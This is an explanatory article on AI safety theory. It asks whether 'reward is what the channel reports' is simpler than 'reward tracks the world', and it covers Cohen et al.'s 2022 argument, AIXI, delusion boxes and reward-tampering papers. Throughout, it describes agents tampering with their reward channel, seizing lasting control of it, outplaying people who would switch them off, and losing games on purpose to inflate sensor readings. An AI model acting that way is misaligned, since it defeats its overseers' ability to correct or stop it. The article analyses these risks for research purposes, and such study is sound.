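# Is "reward is what the channel reports" a simpler hypothesis than "reward tracks the state of the world"?

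## What are the two hypotheses, and how are hypotheses measured in bits?

In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error to act in ways that bring a higher number, called the reward. Its designers choose the reward to stand for something they care about, such as a won game or a cured patient. The software has only the reward and its other observations, so it has to infer what the reward depends on. It may conclude that reward depends on what the designers cared about, or that it depends on the signal that carries it. In the second case, its best plan is to take control of the signal, which AI-safety writers call wireheading. According to a familiar argument, a learner that prefers simple explanations will lean towards the second conclusion, because "reward is whatever number arrives" is shorter to write down than a description of winning or of health. Checking that argument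 requires two precise hypotheses and a way to measure their length.

### The box and the camera

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) introduced their argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* with a deliberately easy case. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. The box is always right. Cohen explained in a Hear This Idea interview, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, that the box is magic to remove the separate problem that any real report on the state of the world might be flawed.

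A camera points at the number on the box, a character-recognition program converts the image into a number, and the computer passes that number to the learning program as its reward. This physical and software path is the *reward channel*.

Now the learning program looks back over its past rewards and asks what they matched. Cohen offers two answers:

- The reward equals the number on the box. Cohen calls this the "distal model", distal meaning far from the program's own computation. Here it is the *world-state hypothesis*: reward is a function of the state of affairs that it was meant to indicate.
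- The reward equals the number the camera sees. This is Cohen's "proximal model", and here the *signal hypothesis*: reward equals the number arriving at some point of the reward channel.

The camera is only one point we could choose. As Cohen notes, one could equally pick the number that travels down a wire after character recognition, and there is a whole class of such hypotheses. The camera version is enough for now.

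The world-state hypothesis is r = b, where r is the reward and b is the number on the box at a given moment. The signal hypothesis is r = c, where c is the number in front of the camera at the same moment. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, b = c at every moment, so any record that fits one hypothesis fits the other exactly, however long the record is.

The two hypotheses predict different rewards when someone places a sheet of paper with a 1 written on it between the box and the camera. If the box shows 0.4, the world-state hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.4 and the signal hypothesis predicts a reward of 1. In Cohen and Hutter's article for general readers, republished by The Decoder, the agent runs this experiment, receives the number on the paper as its reward, and can no longer believe that its rewards have always matched the number on the box.

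The outcome is lopsided, and the lopsidedness is built into the set-up. Every reward reaches the program through the channel, so a mismatch between box and channel always counts against the box. The abstract of the 2022 paper has a phrase for the other side of this: if the agent concludes that the sending of the reward was itself what satisfied people, "no observation can refute that". (A particular version of the signal hypothesis can still fail. If the character-recognition program misreads a 7 as a 1, the camera version is wrong and the wire version survives.)

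### Agent, environment, action, observation, reward

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) uses the standard definition of an *agent*, a system that interacts with an external *environment*. At each step, the agent chooses an *action* using a *policy*, a rule that maps the agent's internal state to an action. The environment responds with an *observation*, which the agent uses to update its internal state. The goal is to find a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards.

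Cohen and Hutter trace the problem to 1933, when the pathologist William Thompson wondered how to assign two untested treatments to a stream of patients to cure as many as possible. Giving a treatment is the action and a cure is the reward. The problem is difficult because the doctor doesn't know at first how the treatments affect cures and has to learn this while treating people.

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) splits the agent's input in each cycle into an ordinary observation and a reward, both of which come from the environment. He does this because people will in the end be the environment that the agent communicates with, and they want to dictate what is good and what is wrong. In the box example, the camera, the wire and any sheet of paper are therefore as much a part of the environment as the box, so the agent's actions can, in principle, affect them.

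### Length in bits

A hypothesis about an environment is, here, a computer program that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs the resulting observations and rewards. The *description length* of a hypothesis is the number of bits in the shortest program, in a fixed language, that expresses it. For a string of symbols, this quantity is called Kolmogorov complexity. A string of a million zeros has a very short description because a small loop can print it, while a list of a million coin flips almost always has no description shorter than the list itself.

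Such a program has two parts. The *world model* predicts how the world develops and what the agent observes. The *readout rule* selects which quantity in the world model is the reward. In the box example, both hypotheses can use the same world model, including the box, the camera and the light travelling between them, and differ only in which quantity the readout rule selects.

No general procedure computes description length. As Hutter notes, one can only approach it from above. A working program shows that the description length is at most the length of that program, but there is no general way to prove that no shorter program exists. Description length also depends on the choice of language, by an amount that Hutter treats as a constant.

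Hutter converts program lengths into degrees of belief using an idea of Ray Solomonoff's from the 1960s. If a universal computer (one that can run any program) reads fair coin flips in place of a program, the chance that the flips spell out a particular program of n bits is 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the chance. A prior is how plausible a hypothesis is before any data come in, and one that gives every program this chance as its weight is called a *universal prior*.

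If one program is 10 bits shorter than another, its weight is 2^10, or 1,024, times larger, so the prior odds are about 1,000 to 1 in its favour. A 20-bit difference gives odds of about a million to 1, and a 30-bit difference gives about a billion to 1. These differences are small by the standards of ordinary software, since 30 bits is less than four characters of plain text in the usual eight-bit encoding.

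Many programs can express the same hypothesis, such as a short version and several padded ones, and each adds a little to the hypothesis's weight. Odds calculated from the shortest programs alone are therefore approximate. Some papers avoid this issue by weighting hypotheses directly. *Quantum AIXI* (2025), for example, gives each environment a weight proportional to 2 to the power of minus its description length. Hutter weights programs, but remarks that the choice is unimportant because every program has an equivalent one about as long as the shortest description.

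Data usually soon outweigh a prior. Under Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the data are the prior odds multiplied by how much better one hypothesis predicted the data than the other did. But when both predicted the data equally well, that factor is 1 and the odds don't change. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), by Samuel Rathmanner and Marcus Hutter, gives an everyday example. If your watch shows one o'clock, it could be one o'clock and the watch is right, or it could be three o'clock and the watch is two hours slow. The reading fits both hypotheses, yet nobody considers them equally likely. The difference must come from the prior, which depends on program length for an agent with a universal prior.

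The bits matter in the box example because, as long as the camera has a clear view of the box, the agent ends training with the same odds between signal and world state that it started with.

Hutter reports a theorem that, for any computable environment, an agent's predictions under the universal prior approach the true probabilities as the record grows. The theorem covers only predictions along the history that actually happens. If that history never includes a sheet of paper, both hypotheses predict it perfectly, and the theorem can hold without the agent ever learning what a sheet of paper would do.

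### AIXI

Hutter's AIXI is an agent that combines this prior with a rule for choosing actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture* compares AIXI to an ideal scientist who starts with no knowledge of the environment and narrows down the possibilities as data come in.

In words: take every program that could be the environment. Throw out those that, given the agent's past actions, fail to reproduce the observations and rewards it has received. Weight the survivors by length. For each possible policy, work out the total reward it would collect in each surviving environment, and average those totals using the weights. Then take the action that the best policy recommends, receive the next input, and start again. As a formula, in slightly simplified notation:

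**p\* = the policy p that maximises Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · V(p, q)**

The sum runs over all programs q that reproduce the history so far. Here ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, and V(p, q) is the total reward that policy p collects in environment q from now until some fixed horizon. The candidate policies are those that agree with the actions already taken.

Both hypotheses about the box are included in this sum. The world-state program computes the number on the box and outputs it as the reward, while the signal program outputs the number in front of the camera. Both remain in the sum while the camera's view of the box is clear, and their relative weight can determine what the agent does. In a toy calculation made for this reference, these two programs are the only survivors and the box shows 0.4. Plan A improves the world a little, so that the box shows 0.5 for the next 100 steps. Plan B leaves the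 world alone and holds a sheet with a 1 on it in front of the camera for 100 steps. Plan A yields a total reward of 50 under either program. Plan B yields 100 if the signal program is right and 40 if the world-state program is right. With equal weights, plan B averages 70, which is better than plan A. If the signal program is 10 bits longer than the world-state program, plan B averages about 40.06, which is worse than plan A.

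Nobody can run AIXI, because its sum covers infinitely many programs and no algorithm can compute it. Hutter built a reduced version limited to programs of length at most l and running time at most t, but its computation time is on the order of t times 2 to the power of l, so each extra bit of permitted length doubles it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Hutter co-wrote, presents AIXI as a theoretical limit on machine intelligence and compares the gap between AIXI and a practical system to the gap between thermodynamics and an engine blueprint. The report also points out that AIXI is outside its own set of hypotheses, because an uncomputable agent cannot appear in a list of computable environments.

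AIXI is useful here because its preference for short hypotheses is explicit and exact. In a practical learning system, any such preference is implicit and hard to measure. A result about AIXI applies to such a system only to the extent that the system ranks hypotheses similarly.

### The gap D and the two claims

Let the *gap D* be the description length of the signal hypothesis minus that of the world-state hypothesis, in bits. Under a universal prior, the odds in favour of the signal hypothesis are 2^(−D) to 1. If the signal hypothesis takes 480 bits and the world-state hypothesis takes 500 (invented figures), D is −20 and the odds are about a million to 1 in favour of the signal hypothesis. If the lengths are swapped, D is +20 and the same odds favour the world-state hypothesis.

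Two quite different claims about D circulate under the heading of simplicity.

The *strong claim* is that D is negative for every world-state hypothesis that fits the data. This is the exact form of the familiar argument from the beginning, that "reward is what the channel reports" is shorter than "reward tracks the state of the world" however one spells out the latter. A single world-state hypothesis that fits the data and is no longer than the channel hypothesis would refute the claim.

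The *weak claim* is that D, even if positive, is small enough that the agent would still consider the signal hypothesis. At D = +10, the signal hypothesis starts with a probability of about 1 in 1,000, and a careful agent might still think it worth testing if the test were easy. The third assumption of the 2022 paper, as Cohen restates it, is a weak claim in this sense.

No fixed number of bits makes the gap between two hypotheses too large for testing to be worthwhile. Cohen gave an extreme example on the Hear This Idea podcast. An agent that thinks one hypothesis is a billion times likelier than the other, and cares only about its next five rewards, shouldn't bother to test which is right. Odds of a billion to 1 are a gap of about 30 bits. If the same agent cared about a long enough future, and the test sacrificed little enough reward, the test may be worth running despite that gap.

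## What did the 2022 paper claim about simplicity?

One of the paper's six assumptions concerns simplicity, and it is only the weak claim that an advanced agent should not have a large bias against the signal hypothesis. In the abstract, Cohen and colleagues make no claim about simplicity and write only that the agent "may conclude" that the reward itself was the point. This account of the paper is based on the abstract and on the authors' restatements, chiefly an essay in which Cohen defends the assumptions one at a time.

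### The six assumptions

Slightly shortened, and with the job that each one does in the argument, the assumptions are:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent comes up with hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human does. The environment includes whatever produces the reward, so both the box and the camera get onto the agent's list of candidates.
2. An advanced agent that plans under uncertainty probably understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts on that understanding. It therefore has a reason to find out which candidate is right.
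3. An advanced agent probably doesn't have a large inductive bias against the signal hypothesis and in favour of the world-state hypothesis. This keeps the signal hypothesis on the list until the agent can test it.
4. Experiments that separate the two hypotheses exist, and they look cheap under either hypothesis. So the agent runs one, and stops believing that its reward follows the box.
5. If nobody can conceive of a theoretical argument that rules out some achievement, it is probably possible for an agent with enough kinds of action open to it. The achievement that matters here is lasting control of the reward channel.
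6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in a game, if winning is possible at all. The weaker players are the people who would like to switch it off.

Some critics of Assumption 1 object that a system trained with rewards need not pursue reward. Cohen replies that an agent can't do well at a series of unfamiliar video games without working out what produces reward in each. Cohen has designed a pessimistic agent that violates Assumption 2, but he thinks developers are unlikely to build such an agent by accident.

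### What Assumption 3 requires

An *inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner favour one hypothesis over another before the data distinguish them. For an agent with a universal prior, this bias is determined by program length, so Assumption 3, like the weak claim, sets an upper limit on the gap D.

Cohen writes that the assumption "does not claim there will be an inductive bias favoring μprox", his symbol for the signal hypothesis. In the Hear This Idea interview, he expected the two hypotheses to be comparably plausible, or at least that the world-state hypothesis wouldn't start out "way more plausible a priori". Cohen and Hutter similarly argue in The Decoder that an agent without "strong innate convictions" about minor details of the world should take both possibilities seriously.

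The premise can be this weak because the prior only has to lead the agent to run the experiment with the sheet of paper. Once the reward matches the paper, the world-state hypothesis is ruled out, however high its prior was.

If the strong claim were true by a comfortable margin, the agent would favour the signal hypothesis before testing anything and could go straight to controlling the camera. Assumptions 2 and 4, which are about testing, would then be largely unnecessary. Their inclusion suggests that the paper's argument doesn't rely on a bias towards the signal.

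Cohen's position falls between two views that he thinks are wrong. He thinks earlier discussions of AI risk assumed that a reinforcement learner would entertain only the signal hypothesis. Some of his critics argue that an agent could come to believe the world-state hypothesis. He agrees, but thinks they confuse entertaining this hypothesis with entertaining only this hypothesis. An agent certain of the world-state hypothesis wouldn't tamper with its reward, and Cohen wouldn't call its certainty a mistake, since the hypothesis is a valid interpretation of the past rewards. But he doubts that a very advanced agent would be so certain, because certainty about the goal would probably limit its performance in many settings.

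### Why Cohen expects the bias to be small

His main reason is that an agent doing real work in the world needs a detailed world model anyway. If its tasks require it to understand computers, cameras and the infrastructure around them, its model already includes the camera. He said in the interview that representing the hypothesis that reward follows the camera is then no longer "very expensive".

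That leaves agents whose tasks don't require a model of the real world. Cohen accepts that such agents can be useful, and mentions AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaTensor, which searches for faster ways to multiply matrices. But these systems work in small artificial worlds because a person noticed that solutions found there would be useful outside. A very advanced agent could spot such problems better than we can, so Cohen expects operators with real-world goals to see little point in confining it to an artificial world. This forecast about what developers will want seems less certain to me than the point about the camera.

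He also expects developers to supply many advanced agents with pretrained world models, much as they reuse pretrained models today. An agent that starts with such a model can already represent the camera, which makes the channel hypothesis simpler. It can also already represent people, illnesses and cures, so the world-state hypothesis becomes simpler too. A rich world model therefore moves D towards zero from either side, which is all Assumption 3 needs, but it doesn't settle whether D is positive or negative.

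Cohen's last reason is about dogmatism. Dismissing, without evidence, a hypothesis that a human would find reasonable is roughly what being dogmatic means, and dogmatism tends to make people less competent. An agent that dismissed the signal hypothesis would probably dismiss many other reasonable hypotheses too, and be less competent as a result. The weak point is the step from one hypothesis to many, since a bias could apply to this one alone and do the agent very little harm elsewhere.

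Cohen discusses how designers might create a narrow bias. One of his interviewers suggested putting sheets of paper in front of the camera during training and telling the agent that the resulting rewards don't count. Cohen answered that telling the agent this also requires a mechanism, such as a button that operators press to mark a reward as wrong. The button leaves the world-state hypothesis unchanged but makes the signal hypothesis a bit longer, because reward is now the number the camera records only while nobody is pressing the button, and the hypothesis must also cover what happens when somebody is. Cohen thinks that more changes of this kind might lengthen the signal hypothesis enough for the agent to ignore it, and he presents this as an idea for others to investigate.

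The signal hypothesis can avoid the extra length if the button works by blocking numbers before they reach the learning program. In that case, "reward is the number that reaches the program" fits all the data without a clause about the button. The designers would have lengthened only the camera version of the hypothesis, not a version that refers to a later point in the channel.

### The chess-only agent

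Cohen's own counterexample to Assumption 3 is an agent that has only ever seen chess boards and played chess. On one account of its situation, the world is a chess board and reward comes from winning. On the other, the world is Earth, where a computer is simulating chess games, and reward comes from the memory cell that is supposed to record whether the agent has won. The first account takes much less to specify, so he expects a huge bias in favour of the world-state hypothesis.

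Such an agent would assume that reward comes from winning and wouldn't bother to test the alternative. It is also hard to see how it could run a test, since it can only move pieces. Cohen imagines it trying to send a message to the people watching through its choice of pawn moves. If it did somehow make the memory cell record something other than whether it had won, it would learn from the result like any other agent.

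The example also matters for the strong claim, since one counterexample is enough to refute it and Cohen thinks D is large and positive here. He bases this on an informal comparison of the two descriptions. His version of the signal hypothesis includes a whole planet, and we would need to count bits to tell whether it has to.

The chess and magic box examples differ in how much the agent has to model to predict what it sees. The chess-playing agent can predict its observations without knowing that computers exist, but a robot that repairs computers can't. Cohen therefore says that whether Assumption 3 holds can depend on the agent and its setting.

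### What Cohen's credences are about

Cohen put numbers on the failure of each assumption. For Assumption 3 he gave three:

- 25% that it fails for at least 35% of the agents in question
- 10% that it fails for at least 75% of them
- 3% that it fails for at least 90% of them

The figures concern extremely advanced agents run by people who aren't trying to avoid the paper's assumptions. They are conditional on at least ten people, companies or AI systems running such agents. The 25% is therefore a credence about how common a large bias will be across a population of future agents, not the probability that the signal hypothesis is the longer one or that a particular agent will dismiss it.

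Cohen deliberately tilted every credence in the essay towards survival. He wrote it for a prize competition, to show that the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI is above 35%, and he wanted that conclusion to hold even on generous assumptions. He warns readers not to assume that his real credences are close to these. The 25% is best read as a concession that he was willing to defend against someone more optimistic.

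Cohen gave similar figures for Assumptions 2 and 4, and lower ones for the other three, even though those three concern much smaller shares of agents. The shares matter because the argument can fail for different agents for different reasons. One might have a large bias against the signal hypothesis, while another can't experiment without giving up much reward. This kind of luck protects everyone only if every agent breaks at least one assumption, and Cohen put the probability of that at 10%.

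### Who makes the strong claim?

Nobody seems to have fixed a programming language, written out the two hypotheses in it, and published a careful argument for the strong claim. The existing sources are a remark in a comment thread and several more careful arguments that resemble the strong claim but compare something else.

The remark appears in the comments on *The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014), a LessWrong post. One commenter had argued that an agent's goals should be defined over its world model, because goals defined over a sensory channel are bound to go wrong. Another, Houshalter, replied that predicting the input to a sensory channel is "easy and straightforward", and wondered how anyone would write a function that assigns a sensible value to the state of an arbitrary Turing machine (a simple mathematical model of a computer).

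Houshalter was talking about the designer's job, though the comment is easy to misread as the strong claim. A designer who wants to define a goal over world states has to write something that works for whatever world model the agent ends up with, which is why the comment mentions arbitrary machines. A world-state hypothesis needs much less, because it comes with one particular world model and its readout rule only has to find the right quantity in that model.

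The most careful argument close to the strong claim is Yudkowsky's (2016), in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*. In his example, an AI system must put a strawberry on a pedestal. To teach it what a strawberry is, one person places objects in front of its camera and a second person presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry. She slips on a banana peel and presses the button for a scarf. A theory about what makes the button go down can explain that press, but no theory about strawberries can. Yudkowsky concludes that, for a system that understands enough of the world, the best model of the training data will always be whatever causes the button press.

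The button hypothesis wins here because it fits the data better. Yudkowsky calls the model that includes the second person's psychology "more complicated", and expects the system to adopt it only once it is intelligent enough to use it. He also speaks of the "real" simplest relation re-emerging after designers have suppressed it. This is about as close as he comes to the strong claim, and he still supports it by predictive accuracy. That advantage disappears in the magic-box example, because the box is always right and the camera has a clear view of it, so the record contains no cases like the scarves, where one hypothesis fits better than the other.

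*Reward button alignment* makes a claim about ease of learning. It argues that the process that assigns credit for rewards should easily pick out a button press, which is conspicuous and comes immediately before the reward every time, whereas a desire to be helpful is a more abstract target. This may well be true of many learning systems, but a conspicuous event can still take a long program to describe, and AIXI considers every program from the start.

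*Kolmogorov Complexity, Solomonoff Induction, and the Philosophical Limits of Aligned AGI* (2026), an essay on a personal website, does discuss a universal prior. It argues that when two reward functions agree on everything the agent has encountered, the prior will favour the simpler one, "which need not be the intended one", but it doesn't say that the simpler one is the signal. Later, though, it suggests that human values may have a short description, such as what a fully informed and coherent human would prefer, and that shortcuts win only when hypotheses are also penalised for their running time. The essay offers little support for this beyond the phrase itself, which is short in English because the reader already knows what a human is. "Whatever number arrives" is also short because it relies on what the reader already knows.

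Cohen and Hutter, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, had already made a related comparison in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), written with a third co-author. That paper analyses an agent that works inside a sealed room, and assumes that any sufficiently accurate world model in which the reward depends on events outside the room needs more memory than the true model, because it has to represent the outside world as well as the room. It measures memory rather than program length, and it distinguishes events inside the room from events outside it, rather than a signal from what it stands for. But as in the chess example, a hypothesis becomes more complex when it includes something the agent doesn't otherwise need to model, which is the outside world for the agent in the room and the computer for the chess player.

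If the agent has to model everything anyway, the only added complexity comes from pointing to one item in the model. Carlsmith estimates this added complexity for trained neural networks in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*. He is asking whether training favours models that behave well only as a way to gain power later, which depends partly on how much simpler one goal can be than another. Suppose a network has 2^50 concepts that could serve as goals. Fifty bits are enough to give each its own address, so at one parameter per bit, pointing to a typical concept takes at most about 50 more parameters than pointing to the one with the shortest address. That is a negligible share of a network with a trillion parameters. Carlsmith doesn't claim that reward has a shorter address than the goal the designers specified, and in his made-up illustration reward has the longer one.

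His estimate supports Cohen's view that a rich world model makes the extra complexity small. But under a universal prior, a 50-bit difference amounts to odds of about a quadrillion to 1, so an addition that is tiny relative to the world model could still violate Assumption 3.

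## Does an AIXI-type agent have to guess what its reward is?

AIXI doesn't. Hutter's formula tells it to maximise the numbers it receives, so it never has to work out what it is supposed to want, only what will make those numbers larger. Other kinds of agent do have to work it out, and the argument about short hypotheses applies differently to each. Three designs are easy to confuse:

- A *received-reward agent* maximises the number that reaches it. AIXI is one.
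- A *reward-modelling agent* learns a rule for what the number depends on, and plans with that rule.
- A *value learner* treats the number as evidence about a goal that it can't observe directly, so it could in principle dismiss a reading as false.

### AIXI maximises what arrives

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, define a family of AIXI-like agents that differ mainly in their utility function, a rule u that assigns a value between 0 and 1 to any history h of observations and actions. For the reinforcement-learning agent, each observation consists of a reward and some other information, and the utility function is

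**u(h) = the latest reward in h**

This leaves the agent nothing to infer about its goal. For such an agent, "reward is the number that reaches the program" is the definition of reward, not a hypothesis. It takes no bits to specify because there is no alternative to distinguish it from.

AIXI does have to infer which environment produces the number. For AIXI, the two hypotheses about the magic box are competing predictions of that number. Where they disagree, as with the sheet of paper, the world-state program is wrong about how the hardware behaves.

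Genewein and colleagues write that AIXI considers all computable reward functions as hypotheses about the world. Each of these functions is the part of an environment program that produces the next reward number, so considering them does not mean that AIXI is guessing at its goal.

Two LessWrong commenters argued over this point while debating whether a powerful AI algorithm could be simple. One objected that AIXI needs a way to convert each state of the world into a single number, and that this conversion didn't look simple. The other replied that AIXI does no conversion, because in each cycle it receives an observation and an integer, and the integer is the reward. The agent therefore doesn't compute the reward from the rest of its input. Working out where the integer comes from is part of its ordinary job of finding programs that reproduce the input. The first commenter asked what supplies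 the integer and, on hearing that a human operator does, complained that leaving the hard part to someone else doesn't solve it.

The commenters were talking about different things. The second was right that AIXI's own code contains no function from world states to reward. But the operator does convert world states into numbers, and the operator is part of the environment, so a program that predicts the integer correctly has to reproduce that conversion somehow. This is also true under the signal hypothesis, because "reward is the number in front of the camera" predicts nothing until the program also specifies which number will be there.

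### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau give their agents access to a *delusion box*, which is any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its inputs before it receives them. The sheet of paper in front of the camera is a crude example. In their setup, each action has two parts, one that affects the world and one that is a program for the box to run. At first the box passes the inputs through unchanged.

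The reinforcement-learning agent programs the box to output a reward of 1 at every step. To show this, Ring and Orseau compare two bounds. Let P be the probability that the agent assigns to the box's existence, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth more than P per step, since the reward is 1 whenever the box exists. Leaving it alone is worth less than P·r̄ + (1 − P), where the last term generously assumes a perfect reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, once

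**P > 1/(2 − r̄)**

If r̄ is 0.4, that happens when P passes 0.625.

P is the probability that a mechanism exists. The agent never has to decide what its reward means, and Ring and Orseau assume it has already explored enough for P to be as high as their argument requires. So their case for expecting AIXI to take over its reward channel doesn't use the strong claim. Simplicity matters only through its effect on how quickly the agent learns about the box.

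Their three other agents have no reward signal:

- The goal-seeking agent has a fixed goal, which is a test on its observations, and prefers to pass the test early. It uses the box to feed itself the shortest series of observations that passes.
- The prediction-seeking agent gains utility whenever it predicts its next input correctly. It uses the box to feed itself something predictable.
- The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many candidate environments as it can. It has no lasting use for the box, because inputs that it wrote itself teach it nothing about the world behind the box.

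The goal-seeking agent is the most important case here. It is certain of its goal but still cheats, because the goal is a condition on what it sees. Specifying an agent's reward in advance therefore doesn't prevent tampering if the reward is defined only in terms of the agent's inputs.

In the second half of the paper, the environment can also overwrite the agent's code. Ring and Orseau analyse a special case in which the optimal reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because once it has set its reward to 1, it can lose reward only if its code is overwritten. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general AI. They present most of this as "statements" with supporting arguments, not as theorems, and their statement about the knowledge-seeking agent covers only the version that already knows its environment.

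### Goals about the world behind the inputs

Some researchers have tried to give AIXI a goal that refers to more than its inputs. A proposal posted on LessWrong in 2012 changes one term of the formula. It replaces the total reward collected in each program q with a utility U, which takes as its input the program itself and the agent's actions:

**p\* = the policy p that maximises Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · U(q, actions of p in q)**

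The agent still uses its observations to discard programs, but it gains nothing from merely seeing good things, so a delusion box is no use to it unless U assigns value to delusion.

The hard part is writing U, which has to recognise a cured patient or a won game in any program, however the program represents them. People on LessWrong have posed a small test case using Conway's Game of Life, a grid world with a few fixed rules and moving patterns called gliders. The task is to specify an agent that makes gliders, rather than one that makes itself see them, without fixing in advance how its hypotheses represent the grid. They considered this unsolved even for an agent with unlimited computing power.

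*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) takes a similar approach. The agent doesn't know its environment at first, so Hibbard defines utility through a specification that the agent matches to its environment model after learning one. In his example, the agent can set its own observations directly, which amounts to a delusion box, but its utility comes from the model.

These agents don't compare hypotheses about reward, since the designer has already chosen U, but program length matters to them in a way it doesn't to AIXI. Suppose one program simulates a city, another simulates only the video feed from that city, and both always produce the same inputs. AIXI can treat the two programs as interchangeable. The difference matters to an agent whose U depends on the city, and because no observation can distinguish the programs, their relative lengths determine how much weight the real city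 gets in the agent's plans.

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) generalise AIXI to any continuous utility function over interaction histories, whether or not it involves rewards. One reason they give, citing the 2022 paper, is that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they gave it. The continuity condition excludes goals that have no best policy. For example, if an agent gets utility 1 − 1/t for first acting at step t and 0 for never acting, it should act eventually, but waiting one more step is always better.

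A utility function over programs can be rewritten in this history-based form, at least for an agent with a finite lifetime. This report derives the new function by assigning each complete history the average of U over the programs that fit it, with each program weighted by 2^(−ℓ(q)). Every policy then has the same expected utility as before. The new utility function depends on program lengths, so it now includes the agent's preference for short explanations.

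### An agent that learns a reward model

Cohen's two models of the magic box fit most naturally into a design with an explicit reward model. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) write reward as R(S; Θ), a function of the state S with parameters Θ. An agent that doesn't know Θ needs a prior over its possible values, which it can update using its past states, actions and rewards. In their running example, an agent in a grid world pushes objects into a goal area, and its reward is the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks. An agent that doesn't know this rule can learn it by pushing in one object at a time and watching the reward.

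In such a design, "read the number on the box" and "read the number in front of the camera" are two values of Θ attached to the same world model. D is the difference in length between these two readout rules.

But the agent can compare the two hypotheses only if it can express both. If Θ only sets how much a diamond and a rock are worth, no value of Θ makes the reward depend on a camera. The signal hypothesis then has a prior probability of zero, and the agent violates Assumption 3 by construction. A universal prior never excludes a hypothesis this way, because it covers every program.

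Everitt and his co-authors also distinguish two kinds of tampering, and the magic box allows both. A sheet of paper changes the input to the reward function, while rewriting the character-recognition program changes the function itself. An agent that believed the camera version of the signal hypothesis would expect only the sheet of paper to work, whereas one that believed the wire version could expect either to work.

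If such an agent keeps receiving rewards and plans for the numbers it expects to receive, it is much like AIXI with the environment program split into two labelled parts, and it will correct its learned rule when a prediction fails. If the operators stop sending rewards after training and the agent keeps planning with its learned rule, that rule is effectively its goal, and there are no later rewards to correct it. A small prior preference between the two rules could then have lasting consequences.

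### A value learner can still deceive itself

Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) contrasts reinforcement learners, which maximise expected reward, with value learners, which maximise a utility function they don't know at first. The designer gives a value learner a pool of possible utility functions and a rule for what counts as evidence about them. *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates this with a drone that brings you a sandwich. It should fly to your home or your workplace, depending on where you are, so learning your location should change its utility function.

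Treating reward as evidence doesn't by itself remove the incentive to tamper. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) imagine a chess-playing agent and a judge who knows the true utility function. The judge issues an inner reward based on the state of the world, but the agent's actions can distort that reward before the agent receives it, for example by fixing a sensor at 1. The agent then discards every utility function that is inconsistent with the reward it received.

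This agent provably behaves exactly like an ordinary reinforcement learner. Once it has received reward r in some state, every remaining candidate utility function assigns that state a value of r. Its expected utility is therefore r, and the way to increase that utility is to increase the reward reading.

In one of their examples, the agent can either reach a neutral position or lose. It assigns probability 2/3 to the true utility function, which values the neutral position at 0 and a loss at −1, and 1/3 to a function that values a loss at 1. Its best plan is to lose on purpose with the sensor stuck at 1. A reading of 1 after a loss rules out the true utility function, so the agent ends up certain that losing is worth 1.

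Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to permit an action only if two predictions of the reward agree for every state the agent might reach. The agent makes one prediction from its model of its sensors and the other from its current beliefs about the utility function. A sensor stuck at 1 fails this test, because the agent is certain of reading a 1 but not certain that the state is worth 1. For permitted actions, the agent effectively uses its current beliefs to value the outcome. Losing is then worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, and the neutral position is better.

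They also tested this in a toy model with 20 states and 10 utility functions. The reinforcement learner always chose a state that inflated its reward to the maximum. Under most settings, the restricted agent had only undistorted states to choose from. Their theory covers only a single action followed by a single reward, and they leave open how designers would make the two predictions consistent in general.

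Description length matters again in an appendix to the paper. Suppose the pool includes a utility function that values each state by the reward it displays after distortion. This function agrees with every reward the agent will ever receive, whether or not the reward has been tampered with. It is the signal hypothesis in the form of a utility function, and the restriction on actions doesn't remove it. Everitt and Hutter suggest that its prior weight may be too small to matter, but they don't calculate that weight. Their suggestion amounts to hoping that D is large and positive. Six years later, Hutter co-wrote a paper that assumes advanced agents probably lack such a large bias.

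### When a reading can count as a false report

A more direct design would give the agent an explicit model of how each state distorts the judge's reward, and have it maximise the inner reward. The agent would then treat a tampered reading as a false report. Everitt and Hutter think this would probably solve wireheading, but fear that the distortion model will be too hard to define in most settings.

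*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) shows how badly an agent can do without good assumptions about how its reward is distorted. Each state has a true reward and a corruption function that turns it into the observed reward. If any corruption is possible, the same observations are consistent with opposite true rewards. An observed reward of 0.9 could be a true reward of 0.9 from an accurate sensor, or a true reward of 0.1 from a sensor that reports 1 minus the truth. Both explanations can be extended to every state without changing the observations, so a policy that collects a lot of true reward under one collects little under the other.

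From this they derive a no-free-lunch theorem about regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knew the facts. Any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy. Their example is a household robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading. The shower reading may be corrupt, but if the robot bakes cakes instead, the cake reading may be the corrupt one and the shower reading correct.

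Limiting the amount of corruption doesn't necessarily help. Even when at most two states are corrupt and the agent can move freely between states, an agent that maximises expected true reward can do as badly as one that maximises observed reward. With ten risky states, either agent can lose 0.9 of a possible 1 in reward per step in the long run. The agent settles on the state that looks best, and no other evidence contradicts the reward reading there.

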